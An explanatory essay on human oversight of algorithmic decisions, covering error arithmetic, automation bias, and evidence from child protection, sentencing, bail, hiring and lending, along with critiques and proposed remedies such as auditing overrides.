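Suppose software decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets 8% of them wrong. An official checks them all, catches 60% of the wrong decisions and wrongly overturns 10% of the right ones. She fixes 48 of the 80 errors but also overturns 92 of the 920 right decisions, so 124 claims end up with the wrong result, compared with 80 if she had not checked them.

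The official struggles to improve on the software because she sees 11.5 right decisions for every wrong one, not because she is especially careless. She helps only if H is more than 11.5 times F. In the table, H stays at 60% and F at 10%, and only the quality of the software changes.

| Software's errors per 1,000 claims | Errors she fixes | Errors she creates | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 180 | 70 | 190 |
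| 80 | 48 | 92 | 124 |
| 20 | 12 | 98 | 106 |

The same person who reduces errors when the software is poor adds them when it is good. Her overrides reduce errors only if more than half of them are right, and in the middle row only 48 of 140 are.

She could do better by intervening less. On the theory's standard assumptions, she would make the fewest errors at her current sensitivity if she overruled the software only on strong evidence. She would then catch about 20% of the wrong decisions and overturn about 1% of the right ones, so checking 1,000 claims would reduce errors only from 80 to 72. To do much better, she would need to become more sensitive. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists obstacles to this, including badly designed screens, too little time, and lapses of attention or motivation.

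This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. If the overseer fixes wrongful refusals but creates wrongful payments, she is worth having as long as a wrongful refusal does at least about twice as much harm as a wrongful payment. In other settings, the errors an overseer creates do more harm than the ones she fixes. Benk (2026) warns that an analyst who needs little evidence to confirm a suspect is more likely to accuse innocent people, even if her overall accuracy stays high.

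It also assumes that each case has a right answer and that overturning a wrong one produces it. This works when a claim is either granted or refused, but a teacher can replace a wrong mark with another wrong mark. A teacher who sets aside the mark on the bereaved pupil's essay has overturned a right output if marks should reflect only the essay, but has corrected a wrong one if they should also reflect what happened to the girl that autumn. Langer, Baum and Schlicker accept that measuring how well overseers detect unfairness requires first choosing a standard of fairness, and Langer, Lazar and Baum add that the competing definitions can't all hold at once.

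### Agreeing too much and too little

H and F also depend on how people react to machines. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of mistake that come from automation bias. In an omission error, the overseer misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. In a commission error, she acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it.

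People who rely on an automated aid can miss many of the problems it fails to flag. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students watched gauges in a simulated flight task, some of them with an automated aid that was usually reliable. When the aid failed to announce an event that the gauges showed, students who had the aid caught 59% of the events, compared with 97% for students without it.

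Experience gives some protection against following wrong suggestions from AI. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The least experienced got about 80% right when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced got 82% and 45% right.

People can also trust machines too little. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research on algorithm aversion, in which people stop using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it is still more accurate than they are. They note that most studies of automation bias involve diagnosis, where a correct answer already exists, while most studies of aversion involve predicting what people will do. Decisions about dismissal and sentencing often depend on such predictions, so an overseer might well err by overriding the algorithm.

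Automation bias lowers both H and F, because reviewers who defer to the system overturn fewer of its decisions. This can leave fewer errors than careful review. An official who accepted the system's decisions on all 1,000 claims without reading them would leave 80 errors, while the conscientious official leaves 124. But her employer would be misleading claimants by telling them that a human had checked their case.

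### Child protection

Laboratory tasks leave out most of what makes decisions about people difficult. The best field evidence comes from American child protection agencies, whose staff decide within minutes or hours whether a report of abuse or neglect justifies an investigation. They risk frightening a family with an unnecessary visit or leaving a child in danger by not visiting.

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which turns official records about a family into a risk score from 1 to 20. The county treated the highest-risk cases as "mandatory" investigations, which staff could decline only with a supervisor's approval. Because of a technical fault, the tool showed some wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues used the fault as a natural experiment, comparing the scores staff saw for 11,802 reports with the scores they should have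 seen.

Staff investigated 66% of the cases that the tool flagged as mandatory, but also 57% of those it had flagged by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the rest. This seems to have been good judgement, because the agency later offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

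This is encouraging, though the staff still went along with more than half of the mistaken flags. Many of the scores differed only slightly from what the tool should have calculated, and a miscalculated score isn't necessarily wrong about the child. The staff also had unusual advantages. They could see the correct records in another system, had heard the allegation, and had done the job without a score. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced workers followed the scores more closely than senior colleagues who had made such decisions before the tool arrived. If the less experienced workers did so because they never learned to judge cases unaided, the county's safeguard will weaken as the older staff retire.

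#### Context and race

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared staff decisions in the same county with those the score alone would have produced. The gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated was 9 percentage points with staff deciding, and would have been 20 points with the score alone. After the county supplied better data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison in an *Extended Analysis* and found gaps of 7.1 points with staff deciding and 17.9 with the score alone.

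The corrected data also reversed the comparison of accuracy between the tool and the staff. In the original analysis, the tool alone would have been more accurate, by 51.0% to 46.5%. In the new analysis, the staff were more accurate, by 50.4% to 48.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw any conclusion about which is more accurate. Both analyses also measure the staff's accuracy against the outcomes the tool predicts, such as a child's removal from home, and an investigation can itself affect those outcomes.

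The racial gap was 7.8 points before the tool, so the staff kept it roughly the same and prevented the tool from widening it. A smaller gap isn't automatically fairer, since one group of children may be in greater need. The staff's words and actions are therefore more informative than the gap.

Cheng and colleagues watched caseworkers at work and mostly saw them using context. One family scored 20, the maximum, largely because of its long history with public services. The caseworker wanted to decline the case because the child was already in custody, so a visit would achieve nothing. Another case had a middling score of 11, but the caseworker was worried by the combination of alleged drug use, truancy, young children and neglected teeth, though not by any one of these alone. Several staff said they took into account that neighbours and professionals report Black families too readily. These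 judgements required staff to imagine a family's circumstances, but not to feel for the family.

One caseworker complained that the score ignored the allegation itself, even one as serious as "Dad killed Mom in front of the kids". Much of the human advantage in Allegheny came from information that a 2016 statistical model couldn't use. A language model could read the allegation, so a newer system might close part of the gap, but staff could still phone the person who made the report and ask what they had seen.

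#### Two randomised trials

*Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a trial with 4,681 children in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five workers discussed each report. For a random half of households, the teams could consult a score that predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years.

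Access to the score reduced an index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Admissions for injuries fell by 21%, from about 17 per 100 children to 13, although chance could more easily explain that result (p = 0.068). The teams didn't carry out more investigations or investigate more of the children with high scores, but they seem to have chosen better which children to investigate within each level of risk. Their notes mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes in the family somewhat more often, and nearly all the benefit came from complicated cases. Grimon and Mills suggest that a summary of the family's history freed the workers to think about the family's current situation.

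The score may also have corrected a human prejudice. Teams without it investigated low-risk Black children far more often than other low-risk children, while teams with it investigated the two groups at about the same rate. Only 170 children in the trial were Black, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

In a second trial, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, 2026) gave supervisors in Northampton County a risk score for some of the 4,752 children in the study. Foster placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and racial disparities didn't widen. These supervisors acted on the score, whereas the Colorado teams mostly used theirs to decide what to discuss.

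These are strong designs, but they test whether an algorithm improves people's decisions. Oversight laws raise the question of whether people improve an algorithm's decisions. Testing that would require letting the algorithm decide alone in some cases, which the law in Colorado ruled out. Grimon and Mills simulated the comparison instead, on assumptions that favoured the algorithm. The teams with the score still did slightly better than the algorithm alone, but the difference was within the margin of error. There was a clearer difference in who would have been investigated, as the algorithm alone would have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income families than workers without it did.

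### Courts

Judges are at least as free to depart from a score as child protection staff, and the results are worse. Virginia introduced risk scores for felony sentencing in 2002. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the scores, but often departed from the recommendations in systematic ways. The scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment.

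Part of the explanation is that judges were lenient towards young defendants, who have a high risk of reoffending. The 2019 version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* connects this to the courts' tradition of treating youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. Courts consider younger defendants less to blame. A researcher who counts only reoffending will record this leniency as a mistake, even if the judge understood the risk and thought that blame mattered more. Even with this leniency, the Washington Informer reports that defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to go to prison or jail after the change, and that their sentences were 12% longer than those of older defendants.

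This could be called either context or sympathy. The score already included the defendant's age, so the judges only gave that fact a different meaning. They did this for a whole class of people, which is fairer than sparing the defendants they happened to like.

Other departures are harder to defend. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite Alex Albright's research on bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. This looks like the partiality that Bloom attributes to empathy, although the judges may have had prejudices unrelated to empathy.

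Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured the quality of individual judges' overrides in bail decisions. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They seem to have made more use of relevant information it lacked and to have reacted less to striking events. A right to have a judge look at the case could therefore help or harm a defendant, depending on the judge. As in Virginia, the finding that 90% did worse holds only if the aim of a bail decision is to predict what the defendant will do.

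### Hiring and lending

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers can counteract a discriminatory system. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to be fair and others from one that discriminated. They report that participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the system was biased.

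Participants overturned about 45% of the advice from either system, so in the model's terms they had no measurable sensitivity to its bias. An overseer without that sensitivity reduces errors only if the AI is wrong more than half the time. Changing the system did more to reduce bias than adding a human overseer. According to EU Policy Lab (2025), the fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions but didn't eliminate it, and it didn't reduce bias about nationality.

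Bias is hard to see in a single case, so this shouldn't be read as a test of how perceptive the participants were. A recommendation to hire Marco instead of Anna may be reasonable, and a pattern of favouring men becomes clear only after a few hundred recommendations. An overseer who sees one file at a time is badly placed to notice that pattern, however much she cares about fairness. A colleague who can see the whole month's results is much better placed. Monitoring a system's overall results is therefore likely to do more against discrimination than reviewing its outputs one by one.

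Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington found an even stronger effect in 2025. They had 528 people screen job applicants with recommendations from a simulated AI whose biases imitated those of real language models. Participants chose applicants of different races at equal rates when they had no AI or an unbiased one. With a biased AI, they favoured the same group as the AI in up to 90% of cases. Some did so even though they thought the advice was poor.

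### People and AI together

These studies differ so much that it is easy to pick the ones that suit a conclusion. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (by 0.23 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The losses came in decision-making tasks, and combinations did better when the task was to create something, such as a text.

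Within this average, the combination beat both people and the AI where people were the better of the two, but adding a person made the result worse where the AI was better. A plausible reason is that people who know more than the AI can also better tell when it is wrong. Grimon and Mills suggest this explanation for the success in Colorado, where workers knew that the score covered only family history and that only they had heard the new allegation.

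If the pattern holds, the case for using oversight to reduce errors weakens as models improve. Early evidence from language models fits this pattern. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76% and those who couldn't scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the second group. The doctors didn't realise how good GPT-4 was at the task. But the written cases contained all the relevant information, which suits a language model. The bereaved pupil's teacher can find out things that aren't in the file, and experiments with fixed case files don't allow for that.

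### Green's critique

In 2022 Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He argued, from evidence like that above, that people can't do what the policies require of them, and that the policies therefore make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems. An agency that couldn't defend letting software refuse benefits can defend it by adding an official who checks the refusals. This reassures the public, lets the vendor blame the official when something goes wrong, and allows everyone to avoid the question of whether the software should be used at all.

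*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes the irony that organisations often buy AI because they think human experts make too many mistakes, and then appoint the same experts to catch the AI's mistakes.

But it also points out that operators have sometimes caught errors, as in the Allegheny study. Green's claim about what people can do is too broad if it covers staff who have their own information, experience and authority. It fits the hiring experiments much better.

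Corrêa and colleagues reply that the extra safeguard is still preferable, at least from a regulator's point of view, even though overseers may rely too much on the system and may lack time or knowledge. This assumes that oversight can only help. Oversight can also do harm even when the overseer works hard, as it did when the official turned 80 errors into 124.

A third response is to keep the requirement and make organisations prove that it works. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine propose mandatory tests of human oversight under the AI Act, because people in their own experiment didn't learn to disregard poor advice. Green would similarly have agencies show evidence that the planned oversight works before they start, but he would also have them justify using an algorithm at all and get public approval.

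Green's argument about legitimacy holds if an agency wouldn't let software refuse benefits without a human signature, because a rule that accepts the signature then makes it possible to use the software. If the agency would use the software anyway, even a mediocre overseer may be better than none, provided she doesn't overturn too many correct decisions. His proposal to put the burden of proof on the agency is sensible in either case. It doesn't refute reasons for human involvement that are unrelated to accuracy, such as having a judge who could be in the defendant's place. But a government that relies on those reasons should say so and stop promising that oversight will reduce errors.

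### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The remedy with the best experimental support is to have overseers judge the case before they see the AI's output. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several ways of making people think before accepting a simulated AI's advice about meal ingredients, including asking for their own answer first. Participants relied less on wrong advice than when they saw the advice with an explanation, but they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. Allegheny's caseworkers also write a recommendation before they run the score. This may be one reason for their independence, though nobody has compared this order with the reverse.

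If teachers mark every essay before seeing the software's mark, they use up most of the time the software was meant to save. A school could instead have them do this for a random tenth of the essays. This would keep them in practice and show how often their independent marks differ from the software's.

Giving overseers enough time is the obvious remedy, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. De-Arteaga and colleagues review research that links time pressure and complex tasks to over-reliance. In Colorado, the score helped most in discussions that lasted at least fifteen minutes, but those were also the harder cases, so the extra time may not explain the benefit. An agency that employs hundreds of overseers should easily be able to test this properly by giving them randomly chosen time limits.

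Overseers need the authority to override the AI, since an overseer who can't change anything has an H of zero, but authority isn't enough. Bail judges have full authority, and most of them use it badly. Allegheny's staff overrode a third of mandatory flags even though they needed a supervisor's approval. Requiring a second person's approval may be useful when the AI is usually right, because it discourages overrides based on a hunch. It would do harm if supervisors refused requests to protect themselves from blame.

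*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* reports that training has inconsistent effects, as does showing how confident the AI is in each output. The effect of training probably depends on its content. Colorado's workers trained on cases in which the score should not decide the outcome, such as a child with no history and a clear allegation of sexual abuse. That teaches people what the score can't capture, which is more useful than a general warning that they tend to trust machines. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, participants who first took a test of their own unconscious associations were 13% more likely to choose applicants who didn't fit racial stereotypes about the job. Explanations of the AI are less promising. In the experiment described in The Parliament Magazine, people still followed poor recommendations after an explanation and several rounds of practice.

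Given this arithmetic, the most direct remedy is to audit overrides to find out whether more than half of them are right. A school could give a second teacher the essay with both marks, without saying which came from the software, and ask which is better. Collecting enough overrides would take time. If the second teacher preferred the override in 24 of 40 essays, the true share could still be anywhere from about 45% to 75%. The school should also check a sample of the marks that the first teacher approved, since an audit of overrides alone would not reveal the errors she missed. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence that being accountable to others reduces automation bias, so the audit might improve her work even before anyone reads the results.

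An audit could also discourage the overrides that people wanted a human to make. A second teacher who sees only the essay will prefer the software's mark for the bereaved pupil, and a teacher who expects this may stop making allowances. To avoid this, overseers could record whether they overrode the software because it made a mistake, because it lacked a fact, or because they chose to be lenient. The second teacher can check a reported mistake against the essay and confirm whether a missing fact is true. To check leniency, the school would have to look at which pupils received it over the whole year, including whether the quiet boy did.
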